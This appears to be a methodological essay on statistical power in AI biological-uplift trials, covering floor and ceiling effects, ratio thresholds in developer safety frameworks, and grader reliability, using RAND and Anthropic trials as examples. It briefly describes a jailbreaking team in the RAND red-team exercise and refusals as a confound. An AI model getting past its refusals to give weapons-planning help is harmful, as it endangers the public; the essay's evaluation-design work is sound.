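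| Success rate in control arm | Per arm, gain of 21.6 points | Per arm, odds ratio of 2.93 | Per arm, success rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 72 | 72 | 94 |
| 10% | 56 | 111 | 214 |
| 6.6% | 49 | 157 | 346 |
| 2% | 37 | 470 | 1,241 |
| 1% | 34 | 921 | 2,525 |

The figures in the lower rows are rough, since an exact test would need somewhat more people. A gain of 21.6 points from a base of 1% requires an odds ratio of about 29, so the second column is less encouraging than it looks. The smallest improvement in underlying performance that a trial with 75 people per arm can detect is about 0.6 standard deviations when 18.8% of the control arm succeeds, 0.8 when 6.6% does and 1.5 when 1% does.

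A trial loses power when both arms stay near the floor, but it can still have high power when only the control arm is at zero. If nobody can do a task without the model, five successes among 75 people in the AI arm are enough for a significant result under Fisher's exact test. The trial then has 90% power if the AI arm's true success rate is about 10%.

### Floors on rubric scales

Under Whitehead's formula, the share of information that an ordinal scale loses, relative to an infinitely fine scale, is the sum of the cubes of the proportions of participants at each level. Suppose that, averaged over the two arms, 80% of participants are at the lowest of five levels and 5% are at each of the others. The cubes add up to 0.5125, so the scale keeps about 0.49 of the information. It would keep 0.96 if participants were spread evenly across the levels. Having most participants at the lowest level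 therefore raises the required sample from 46 to 91 people per arm.

A yes/no endpoint that recorded only whether each plan rose above the lowest level would need 93 people per arm. Distinguishing among the upper four levels therefore reduces the requirement by two people per arm. Splitting each of those levels in half would not reduce it further, but splitting the lowest level into two equal groups would cut it to 51.

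### RAND's red-team study

The RAND exercise organised by Mouton and colleagues used language models from the summer of 2023, so its results are out of date. Its scores are still useful because they show how a study can avoid a floor effect even if it finds no successful plan.

Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a language model, and one had the internet and a different model. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Three extra teams, all with a model, worked on one of the scenarios. Two of these had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. The third was skilled at jailbreaking (getting a model past its refusals) but had no background in biology or operations.

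Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans on a 9-point scale. Scores of 1 to 3 meant a plan was untenable, 4 to 6 problematic, and 7 to 9 satisfactory. The experts discussed their disagreements before giving final scores. A plan's viability was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores.

The geometric mean reflects an attack's need for both biology and operations, but it lowers the scores of uneven plans. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave a viability of 2.37, whereas the ordinary average would have been 2.88. A rule that forfeits points for later steps also lowers scores.

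| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and first model | Internet and second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30 for viability, 0.22 points below the average for the four teams without one. A two-sided test of this difference gave a p-value of 0.64. The test left out three extra teams, which scored 1.25, 2.12 and 5.24. Those scores include the lowest and highest of any team, and no plan was satisfactory.

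With a pass mark of 7, all 15 teams would have failed and the comparison would have contained no information. The 9-point scale did separate the plans, and few scored near the bottom. The small number of teams and the large differences between them limited the study. The published scores imply a standard error of about 0.46 points, so the study had 90% power only for a gain of about 1.4 points. Such a gain would have lifted the average plan from 3.5 to 4.9, which is still problematic.

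Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about one point. That is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been significant, so a true difference of one point would have reached significance only about half the time. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. About twenty times as many is more realistic, because the detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

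Team composition seems to have mattered more than access to a model. The jailbreakers had the highest score of all 15 teams, but the chat logs and interviews suggest that this was because they read published research carefully, not because of the model. Only four experts scored their plan, and they did not discuss it as a group. Group discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The two teams that knew little about either biology or language models came last and third from last, even though they had a model.

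### Why ratios become large and unstable

When few people succeed without AI, a modest gain in percentage points can look very large as a ratio. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but the interval they give with this figure is for an odds ratio. After adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. The odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio, and readers easily mistake one for the other.

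The results for single tests show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Test | Control arm | AI arm | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| Practical work with pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| Coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 |
| Coding task that everyone failed | 0% | 0% | 0 | Undefined |

Virology troubleshooting has the smallest gain in points of the first three rows but the largest ratio, because its control arm scored so low. The ratio for the coding task could not have exceeded 6, because its control arm was at 16.7%.

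Ratios near the floor also depend heavily on luck. Suppose 3 of 60 answers in the control arm are right (5%), compared with 27.7% in the AI arm. The ratio is 5.5. One more right answer in the control arm would lower it to 4.2, and one fewer would raise it to 8.3. If 30 of the 60 control answers were right, one more or one fewer would change the ratio by only about 3%.

Participants can get those few correct answers by guessing. In three of the tests, they had to pick out every correct statement from a list. Someone who guesses each statement by coin toss gets a list of four entirely right about 6% of the time and a list of ten about 0.1% of the time. If the lists are short, a control score of 5% may therefore reflect mostly guessing.

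The conclusion that the models helped does not depend on these ratios. Zhang and colleagues also gave partial credit on the three tests by counting how many statements a participant would have to add or remove to reach the correct answer. Answers in the AI arm were closer to correct on all three tests and at every checkpoint. For results near a floor, researchers should publish both success rates and the difference between them, so that readers don't have to rely on the ratio alone.

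### What failure in both arms shows

A study that finds no significant difference because hardly anyone succeeded in either arm can seem reassuring. A model that leaves nearly all its users unable to do a task has not made many of them dangerous, even if their failed attempts have improved. Mouton and colleagues reasoned similarly when they concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what 2023 models could help with.

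The strength of this argument depends on the number of people tested. If none of n people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, or somewhat less when n is small (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). In the RAND study, none of the 11 teams with a model produced a satisfactory plan, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 24%. In the laboratory trial, four of the 77 people in the AI arm completed the core sequence, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 11.5%. That rate may reassure someone worried about a handful of would-be attackers, but not someone worried about thousands.

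If everyone fails a test, the result might be the same whether or not the model helped. Mouton and colleagues offer three possible explanations for finding no difference. The participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, the study's design may have prevented them from developing a realistic plan, or the task may be very hard. They acknowledge that either of the first two could hide a real threat. Refusals are another possible explanation, because one of the two models declined to answer many detailed questions, and most of the teams that had it complained about this. An attacker with an unrestricted model would not face these refusals.

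People may also fail to get a model to do all it can. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. If this happens in a study where almost nobody succeeds, results in the AI arm may improve as people learn to use the models better, even if the models stay the same. Researchers can check for this by giving the written parts of a task to the model alone.

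The objection is most serious when a study is meant to give early warning. Mouton and colleagues say attack planning might be "just beyond" the models' abilities, but they did not measure how far beyond. A pass/fail result at the floor cannot distinguish a model that is nearly good enough from one that is far from it. The result can support a claim about how rarely these participants succeed with these models in the time available, but not the claim that the model adds nothing. It is also a poor guide to what the next model can do.

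### The case for description

Romero-Severson and colleagues came to prefer detailed observation to hypothesis tests while running their pilot at Los Alamos. The ten participants were laboratory employees with no bench experience. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, a model from 2024. The task took three days, used harmless bacteria and had a pass/fail criterion for each day. Anyone who failed could try again, and an expert briefly advised those who were stuck.

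| Result | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day two, first attempt | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day three, first attempt | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Completed all stages within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

On the first attempt, three people in the AI arm and one in the control arm completed the task. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.26 for this difference. By the second attempt, most of the control arm had succeeded, partly because of the experts' help, so the pilot had no floor effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues considered the task too easy.

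Their observations were still informative. In earlier trials with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model often told people to press a red button that did not exist on their equipment. This suggested that instructions for operating equipment are a weak point, and that developers could reduce risk by having models refuse to give them. Comparing success rates would not have revealed this at any sample size.

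Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that nobody currently uses uplift studies for a simple "go/no-go" decision that requires one unambiguous answer. Gupta and colleagues assume the opposite, because the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks require a decision on whether a model's uplift is large enough to matter. They argue that open-ended red-teaming is good at discovering what can go wrong but cannot by itself establish that a model systematically helps people compared with a baseline. Their argument is the better one when a release depends on the result. Researchers can combine the two approaches, though. Hong and colleagues recorded the steps each participant reached and also tested for differences between the arms.

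A study without hypothesis tests still needs a large sample. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest an AI arm of about 100 people if an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, because researchers would then want to notice uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But an event with a 1% probability has only a 63% chance of occurring at least once among 100 people. A study would need about 300 people to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

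They want a task that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, and they suggest limiting the time, leaving out materials or mislabelling samples to make it harder. This is sensible if the model enables a substantial share of people to succeed, because those successes are easy to detect against a control arm at zero. If the model helps only moderately, the same obstacles create a floor effect, with almost nobody succeeding in either arm. Researchers therefore need some evidence that people with AI can complete the task before they make it harder.

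### Remedies

If researchers make a task easy enough that 18.8% of the control arm succeeds instead of 6.6%, the required sample falls from 157 to 72 per arm. But an easier task may leave out the step that stops real attackers, or the step where the model helps. When Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper for one long design task, the control arm scored 58% and the AI arm 53%. They suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, which models are good at.

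Mouton and colleagues propose a similar shortcut for future studies, which is to give teams background information or the beginnings of a plan. This would save time and make the teams more alike. It would also raise weak teams' scores above the floor, but the study could no longer detect whether AI helped with whatever the researchers had supplied.

Studies can reduce floor effects by recruiting more capable participants. For three of their four weapon types, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in a relevant science. This excluded people who might have had nothing to write, but it also means the results apply only to people with some training. One group also wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Each person started from an existing plan and was compared with themselves, so differences between people matter less.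 But no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement could come from the extra day's work.

When a task is a sequence of steps, most participants never attempt the later ones. Only four of the ten people at Los Alamos reached day three on their first attempt, and all four passed, so we can't tell from the results whether AI helps on that day. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a task into segments that everyone attempts, even people who failed the previous segment. Researchers would supply whatever the earlier work should have produced.

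If participants must complete three stages in sequence and half pass each one, only a quarter of them attempt the last stage. If the stages are tested as separate segments, everyone attempts the last one, which gives four times as many observations of it. The comparison is also fairer, because it includes everyone the researchers randomised and not just those who passed the earlier stages. However, success on each segment, with fresh materials every time, does not show that anyone could carry out the whole sequence. A study can measure both by letting participants attempt the full task first and then giving them the segments they did not reach.

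Researchers can distinguish between poor results by dividing the lowest level of a rubric into several levels or by scoring more components separately. Mouton and colleagues want to split their two broad criteria because two plans can both score 4 for biology for very different reasons. This requires no extra participants, but it helps only if graders can agree on which of two bad plans is worse.

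**Longer trials.** Suppose 6.6% of the control arm and 17% of the AI arm finish by the original deadline, and the rest keep finishing at the same rate. Doubling the time would raise these shares to about 13% and 31%, and the required sample would fall from 157 to 81 per arm. This assumes that the remaining participants are slow, not stuck. Zhang and colleagues collected provisional answers every half hour and found that the control arm's scores hardly changed over time, while the AI arm's improved on most tests. More time might therefore widen the gap between the arms even if the control arm's scores stay at the floor. At RAND, teams had seven weeks and none produced a satisfactory plan.

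**Larger pilots.** Researchers can apply these remedies only if they learn before the study that the task is too hard. A pilot with ten people is too small to show this. If the true success rate is 18.8%, there is a 12% chance that none of the ten succeeds, and zero successes out of ten is consistent with any rate up to 26%. With 40 people, zero successes would rule out rates above about 7%. A pilot that only measures difficulty needs no AI arm, which halves its cost, but the researchers would not learn whether AI helps enough people succeed to avoid a floor effect.

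Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that finding a task that is both realistic and suitably difficult could take an immense amount of pilot testing. For a laboratory trial lasting weeks, even 40 pilot participants may be unaffordable. A cheaper safeguard is to check the overall success rate, with both arms combined, partway through the main trial. Because this rate does not show which arm is ahead, the researchers can recruit more people or extend the deadline without favouring either arm, if they set the rules for doing so in advance.

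## Ceiling effects: when most participants already succeed

In 2024 Anthropic gave eight people fairly basic laboratory protocols. Some could use a version of Claude and the others had only the internet, and everyone did surprisingly well on every task. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence of uplift from this pilot, but the pilot had little chance of finding any. With four people per arm, even four successes with Claude against one without it would give a one-sided p-value of 7% under Fisher's exact test, so the result could have been significant only if everyone in the internet-only arm had failed.

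This is a ceiling effect, in which many participants get the highest possible score, so the scale can't measure differences in performance among them. The pilot was still informative about the control arm, and Anthropic took the result as a sign that tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words, may be less of a barrier than many have suggested.

A ceiling can arise because the task is too easy for the participants, such as a routine protocol given to experts. Both arms then score near the top, and the study has little power to detect uplift. A ceiling can also arise in the AI arm alone. The study then detects uplift easily but can't measure how large it is, or whether a newer model helps more than an older one. Suppose 40% of people succeed without AI, 95% with an older model and 99% with a newer one. About eight people per arm are enough to show that the older model helps.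 Showing that the newer model helps more than the older one takes about 307 per arm, even though the newer model multiplies the odds of success by about five.

### Power near the ceiling

With the usual odds ratio of 2.93, a success rate of 80% in the control arm becomes about 92% in the AI arm. The difference is only 12 percentage points, and the study needs about 135 people per arm, compared with 72 in the planning example.

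A yes/no outcome varies just as much when 10% of people fail as when 10% succeed, so one might expect the ceiling to mirror the floor. But a helpful model moves the AI arm away from the floor and towards the ceiling, which makes the ceiling more costly:

| Size of the minority in the control arm | Participants per arm if the minority succeeds | Participants per arm if the minority fails |
|---|---|---|
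| 20% | 70 | 135 |
| 10% | 111 | 266 |
| 5% | 200 | 530 |

With this odds ratio, a study needs the fewest participants, about 58 per arm, when 37% of the control arm and 63% of the AI arm succeed. Planners who are unsure how hard a task is should therefore prefer one that they expect slightly less than half of the control arm to complete.

The ceiling also limits how large an effect can be. If 95% of the control arm succeeds, a study would need about 163 people per arm even to detect the effect of a model that made every user succeed. A floor doesn't impose this limit, because a powerful model can raise the AI arm's success rate far above a control arm's rate of zero.

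Floor and ceiling effects also have different implications for risk. When both arms are at the floor, few people can do the task even with the model, whereas at the ceiling, most could already do it without the model, so the model can't have made many more people capable of it.

### Why ratios have a maximum

A risk ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the control arm's success rate. If 80% of the control arm succeeds, the largest possible ratio is 1.25. The same limit applies to ratios of average scores on any scale with a maximum. A threshold stated as a ratio may therefore be impossible to reach. A fivefold gain requires a control arm at 20% or below, and a twofold gain one at 50% or below.

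When most participants already succeed, an improvement changes the ratio of failure rates more than the ratio of success rates. If success rises from 80% to 92%, the success rate increases by a factor of 1.15, while the failure rate falls from 20% to 8%, a factor of 2.5.

The cap is another reason to doubt Vaccaro and colleagues' claim that ratios are comparable between studies, since the same ratio may be modest on one task and unattainable on another. They also suggest planning for a ratio of 5, which leads to very small studies if the control arm's success rate is well above zero. If 15% of the control arm succeeds, a fivefold gain means that 75% of the AI arm succeeds. About ten people per arm would give the 95% power they ask for to detect that gain, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a doubling.

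### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Ratio thresholds have already influenced decisions about real models. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It described an uplift trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

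Anthropic had set two thresholds. A ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk, while a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk at acceptable levels. The next table converts these thresholds into the average score that an AI arm would have needed:

| Result or threshold | Average score | Ratio to control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Control arm | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
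| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |
| Lower threshold | 70% | 2.8 |
| Perfect score | 100% | 4 |
| Upper threshold | 125% | 5 |

No model could have reached the upper threshold. If "raw uplift" means the difference between average scores, no model could have met the alternative criterion either, because it would have required a score of 105%.

The mismatch probably arose because Anthropic took the thresholds from an analysis of real-world risk. An untrained person's chance of carrying out an attack is very small, so it can easily rise fivefold. With a rubric that gives partial credit, the control arm scores 25%, and that score can rise at most fourfold. Anthropic considered it conservative to use a similar threshold for a written task, which is a weaker proxy for a real attack. The lower threshold was conservative, but no result could have reached the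 upper one.

In practice the lower threshold mattered more. Claude Opus 4 was below it, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out a dangerous level of uplift, so it released the model with stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution. The caution was justified because small groups leave a lot of uncertainty. If the ± values are 95% confidence limits, the true ratio for Claude Opus 4 could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4.

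The average plan with Claude Opus 4 was 37 points short of a perfect score, and every participant made at least one critical error, so the ratio's maximum didn't come from participants running out of room to improve.

Changes to the rubric can also move the ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift of 2.1 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, from that model's system card. Anthropic gives 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric.

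### Trials with trained biologists

In the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a harder task, in which people with PhD-level training wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. The rubric listed 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably make the protocol unworkable. Anthropic had registered two thresholds in advance, a ratio above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures among participants using the model.

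The control scores in this table follow from the published averages and ratios:

| Model | Average score with model | Control arm | Ratio | Largest possible ratio | Critical failures with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 3.3 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 3.7 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 2.9 | 5.8 |

A ratio of 2 was attainable in all three comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell short of it by about one percentage point of average score. Participants in that model's trial had four days, compared with two in the Claude Opus 4 trial, and the extra time raised the control arm's average. This lowered the largest possible ratio from 3.7 to 2.9. The gain over the control arm grew by almost half, from 22 points to 33, but the ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97. Judged by the ratio alone, the newer model would have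 seemed hardly more helpful than the older one.

In April 2026, Anthropic judged the protocol trial for Claude Mythos Preview by critical failures alone. The rubric had 96 points and the same number of possible critical failures. Six biologists had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Claude Mythos Preview. The model also did the task alone five times.

Participants with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and those with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, while the model working alone averaged 4.0. The best participant protocol had two critical failures, so no participant produced a complete one. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card that includes values from its chart, gives average scores ranging from 0.27 in the control arm to 0.68 for the model alone. At that control score, no arm could average more than 3.7 times the control.

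Anthropic also made the threshold stricter. In November it had treated fewer than 4.5 critical failures as an important signal, but it now called a result notable only if the average fell below 1.8. Claude Mythos Preview would have met the earlier threshold but did not meet the new one. Anthropic had said in November that the thresholds were very conservative and might change, but changing them between models makes it hard to tell whether the risk has grown.

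### Why expert studies are hard to score

Success is easy to define for an established protocol because the expected result is already known. But experts may already be able to follow such a protocol without help, which creates a ceiling. They are more likely to need help with novel work, for which there is no reference answer.

In a post published by METR (2026), Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, writes that he expects studies of expert teams working on novel weapon designs to be much harder to run than studies of novices. Expert teams are harder to recruit, success in new research is harder to define, and the work needs more oversight because its results could be dangerous. He thinks researchers can solve these problems but should start piloting such studies now so that they have time to improve the methods.

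Timing is the strongest part of his case. Models already outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so benchmark scores can no longer rule out a risk. A developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models appeared while the Active Site trial was running. A scoring method that takes a year to develop therefore has to be ready in advance. Pilots could begin without AI, since they first need to establish whether experts working alone already score near the top and whether graders agree on what success means.

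Anthropic met this ceiling effect when it tested Claude Mythos Preview with more than a dozen experts. They could already construct largely feasible catastrophic scenarios, so the feasibility of their plans was a poor measure of the model's contribution. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the experts' ratings of how much the model had helped, from 0 (no more than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare, crucial insights). The median was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

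These ratings avoid the ceiling on feasibility, but they measure perceived help. Experts may misjudge how much the model helped them, as did the programmers who believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Several experts said that the model helped most where they knew least, and one warned that this might be because people find it harder to spot errors outside their own field.

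In a separate trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Claude Mythos Preview to write detailed plans, which outside experts then graded. Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if graders had judged it both substantially improved by the model and credibly executable, but none met both conditions. The trial had no control arm, so the graders had to estimate the uplift from the plans.

Some novel work can be scored objectively. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, tested models on a task that it had also given to 57 people since 2018. The task was to predict how well certain RNA sequences function and to design better ones, and Dyno scored the answers automatically against unpublished data. Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with percentiles of human performance, which avoids the need for a pass mark. On average, the model scored above the 75th percentile on both parts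 but below the best person. No person worked with the model, so this was not an uplift study, but researchers could use a similar task in one. Such a task would measure only one narrow skill, which Anthropic calls necessary but insufficient evidence of the wider ability to design novel biological sequences.

### Whether experts gain less

Experts may gain less from a model than novices do because they know more to begin with and so start closer to the ceiling. Anthropic's results are consistent with this. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 2.53 (38 points) among novices writing acquisition plans and by a factor of 1.82 (22 points) among biologists writing protocols. However, the two groups had different tasks and rubrics, which may explain the difference.

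In OpenAI's study of GPT-4, by contrast, the experts gained more than the students. The experts were not near the ceiling, and only they had the version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Their larger gain could therefore come from their skill at using the model, the absence of refusals, or both. A fair test would give both groups the same version.

It would also need a large sample, because the difference between two gains is subject to chance variation in four groups instead of two. Detecting that experts gain, say, half a standard deviation more than students takes about 137 people in each of the four groups, or 548 in total. Detecting a gain of that size among experts alone takes 137 people in total.

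### Remedies

Researchers can reduce a ceiling effect by making the task harder. If 37% of the control arm succeeds instead of 80%, the required sample falls from 135 to 58 participants per arm. Automated tests of models show how extra difficulty restores differences. On a programming task, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 93.7% of the basic tests, and Anthropic reports 98.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in that model's February 2026 system card. On the complex tests, which left much more room for improvement, Opus 4.5 scored 69.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 65.8%, so the newer model was no better.

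However, a harder task may measure ability that an attacker doesn't need. If the routine protocol is an attacker's only remaining obstacle to a weapon, uplift on an advanced protocol is irrelevant. When experts succeed at the routine protocol without AI, researchers should report this as a finding about that protocol and use the harder task to study a different threat.

Researchers can also limit how much training participants have, as Gupta and colleagues did. This leaves more room for uplift but doesn't show how much a model helps experts.

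A scale without a maximum always leaves room for better results. One of Anthropic's automated tests measures how many times faster a model can make a piece of code. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental setup, well above the threshold of 300, and a better model could still have scored higher. But scores on such a scale keep rising for performance beyond what harm requires, and equal increases in score can represent very different amounts of work. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup about 40.

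Rubrics usually have a maximum, but researchers can split a crowded top level into several, just as they can split the lowest level when most plans are poor. This helps only if the added distinctions matter for the threat being studied.

Counting critical failures separates plans that look equally complete but differ in whether they would work. The count has a limit, because a plan can't have fewer than zero failures, but participants in Anthropic's trials were far from it. The average doesn't show how many plans have no critical failures, which matters most for harm. If the 18 failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 4.3 would mean that about 0.7% of plans had none. At Anthropic's benchmark of 1.8, about 15% would have none, so a warning at that point might come late. If failures cluster in the same people's work, the share would be higher. Anthropic adds that even a perfect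 plan would be hard to carry out, but it should report the share without critical failures alongside the average.

A threshold for critical failures in the AI arm is not capped the way a ratio is, but it measures how well people perform with the model rather than how much the model adds, and the two can differ. Gupta and colleagues found that plans written with the model sometimes received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but they confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A developer still needs a control arm to learn whether the model makes a difference, and should state the threshold as a difference in points or an odds ratio.

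When nearly everyone succeeds, completion times can still differ between the arms, as they did for pipetting in the laboratory trial. Researchers can also count attempts, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* does. Someone who succeeds on the first attempt uses less material than someone who needs five, and places fewer orders that a supplier might notice. Both measures can reveal uplift in efficiency among experts who would have succeeded anyway, but not whether the model helps anyone succeed who would otherwise have failed.

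## Coarse grading scales and disagreement between graders

A study can miss a real effect even when scores stay well away from the floor and the ceiling. Graders may give almost every plan the same two or three scores, or they may disagree about which score a plan deserves. The number of points on the scale, the number graders actually use and how consistently they use them affect power differently, so adding points may not fix either problem. Inconsistent grading usually reduces power the most.

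### Points on the scale and points in use

A scale needs few levels if participants spread evenly over them. With the usual odds ratio of 2.93, Whitehead's formula gives:

| Evenly filled levels | Information kept | Participants per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 59 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 46 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 45 |

Levels that graders never use add no information. Suppose a rubric runs from 1 to 10, but graders give 60% of plans a 6, 20% a 5 and 20% a 7. The rubric is in effect a three-point scale with most plans at the middle level. It keeps 77% of the information, so the study needs about 58 people per arm, only slightly fewer than with a pass/fail endpoint that half the participants pass. If 80% of plans get a 6 and the rest are split equally between 5 and 7, the study needs about 92 per arm.

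Dividing 1 by the square root of Σp̄³, the sum of cubes in Whitehead's formula, gives the number of evenly filled levels that would carry the same information. This number is 2.1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Researchers could publish it with their results, since readers learn little from "a ten-point scale" about how finely the graders distinguished between plans.

Scores may bunch together because the plans are alike, or because graders avoid part of the scale, perhaps because the rubric describes only a few levels. Researchers can check by showing graders pairs of plans with the same score and asking which is better. If graders working separately usually pick the same plan, the plans differ in ways the scores don't show, and clearer descriptions of the levels should help. If their choices look random, telling them to spread out their scores would only add noise.

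### What grader error costs

A score is the quality of the plan plus the grader's error. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality:

reliability = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of grader error)

If graders are equally strict with both arms, their errors don't change the expected difference between the averages. But errors widen the spread of scores, which makes the standardised mean difference smaller:

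observed standardised difference = true standardised difference × √reliability

The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of this difference, so it grows by a factor of 1 ÷ reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, a study needs twice as many participants as it would with perfect grading. Using three evenly filled levels instead of ten adds only about 11% to the required sample.

Grader error also affects how to interpret a minimum detectable effect. OpenAI's figure of 0.83 standard deviations referred to the scores, which include grader error. If the scores had a reliability of 0.7, the true quality of the answers had to improve by about one standard deviation for the study to have its intended power.

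Averaging several graders' scores reduces the error, because independent mistakes partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k graders:

reliability of the average = k × R ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × R]

where R is the reliability of one grader. If R is 0.5, four graders reach 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8, and the study needs only 25% more participants than with perfect grading. The next table applies this to the planning example, which needs 49 people per arm when the measurement is perfect:

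| Reliability of one grader | Participants per arm, one grader | Two graders | Four graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 163 | 106 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 74 | 61 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 60 | 54 |

Whether extra graders are worth paying for depends on what participants cost. At a reliability of 0.5, adding a second grader is a cheaper way to gain power than adding participants if recruiting and supervising each participant costs more than about twice as much as one grading. Going from two graders to four is worthwhile only if each participant costs more than about eight times as much as one grading. A laboratory trial lasting weeks easily exceeds both thresholds, but a one-hour online exercise graded by specialists may not.

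The formula assumes that graders make independent mistakes. OpenAI had a second expert confirm the first expert's scores, which can catch blunders but doesn't provide a second independent score. Graders may also share a weakness, such as being impressed by confident writing. Suppose one grader's true reliability is 0.5 and half the error variance is common to all graders. Four graders together would have a reliability of only 0.62, and adding more could never raise it above 0.67. The shared errors would also raise the correlation between any two graders' scores to 0.75, which researchers would mistake for the reliability of a single grader.

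If graders reward the fluent writing of chatbots, they bias the results in favour of the AI arm, and a larger sample does not remove this bias. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends that researchers shuffle the work, remove identifying information, train graders together and watch for changes in strictness over time. It also suggests setting a minimum reliability, for example 0.70. A study with a reliability of 0.70 needs 43% more participants than one with perfectly reliable grading for the same power.

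Planners can estimate reliability by having two people independently grade the same pilot plans, but a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. With 30 plans, an estimate of 0.7 is consistent with true values from about 0.46 to 0.84. The required sample could therefore be 19% to 117% larger than it would be with perfect grading.

### Why finer scales do not make graders more consistent

Suppose plans' true scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points and a grader's error has a standard deviation of 1 point. Without rounding, reliability is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.80. Rounding to whole points adds a variance of about 1/12 and lowers reliability to 0.79. A hundred-point scale would recover this small loss but leave the grader's error unchanged.

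Coarse steps matter once they are much wider than the grader's error. Steps of two points would lower reliability to 0.75, and steps of five points to roughly 0.56. A sensible step is therefore about as wide as a typical grader's error, which researchers can measure in a pilot study.

Research on questionnaires has not found one best number of scale points. *Four Years in Review* (2020), which covers studies of human-robot interaction, cites one finding that scales with seven to nine points are the most reliable and another that nothing improves beyond six. *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales* (2025) cites a 1939 recommendation of 18 to 24 points and a 1994 study in which a six-point scale was less reliable than a four-point one. We would expect such disagreement if the best number depends on how finely raters can discriminate.

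Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the variation between items with the disagreement between graders. The ICC for the average of all 12 students was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on the 0–10 scale and 0.953 on the 0–100 scale. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the corresponding values for a single student are about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. Widening the range did not improve reliability, but the students could give fractional scores on every scale, so the experiment shows little about how much reliability a scale loses when it permits only a few scores.

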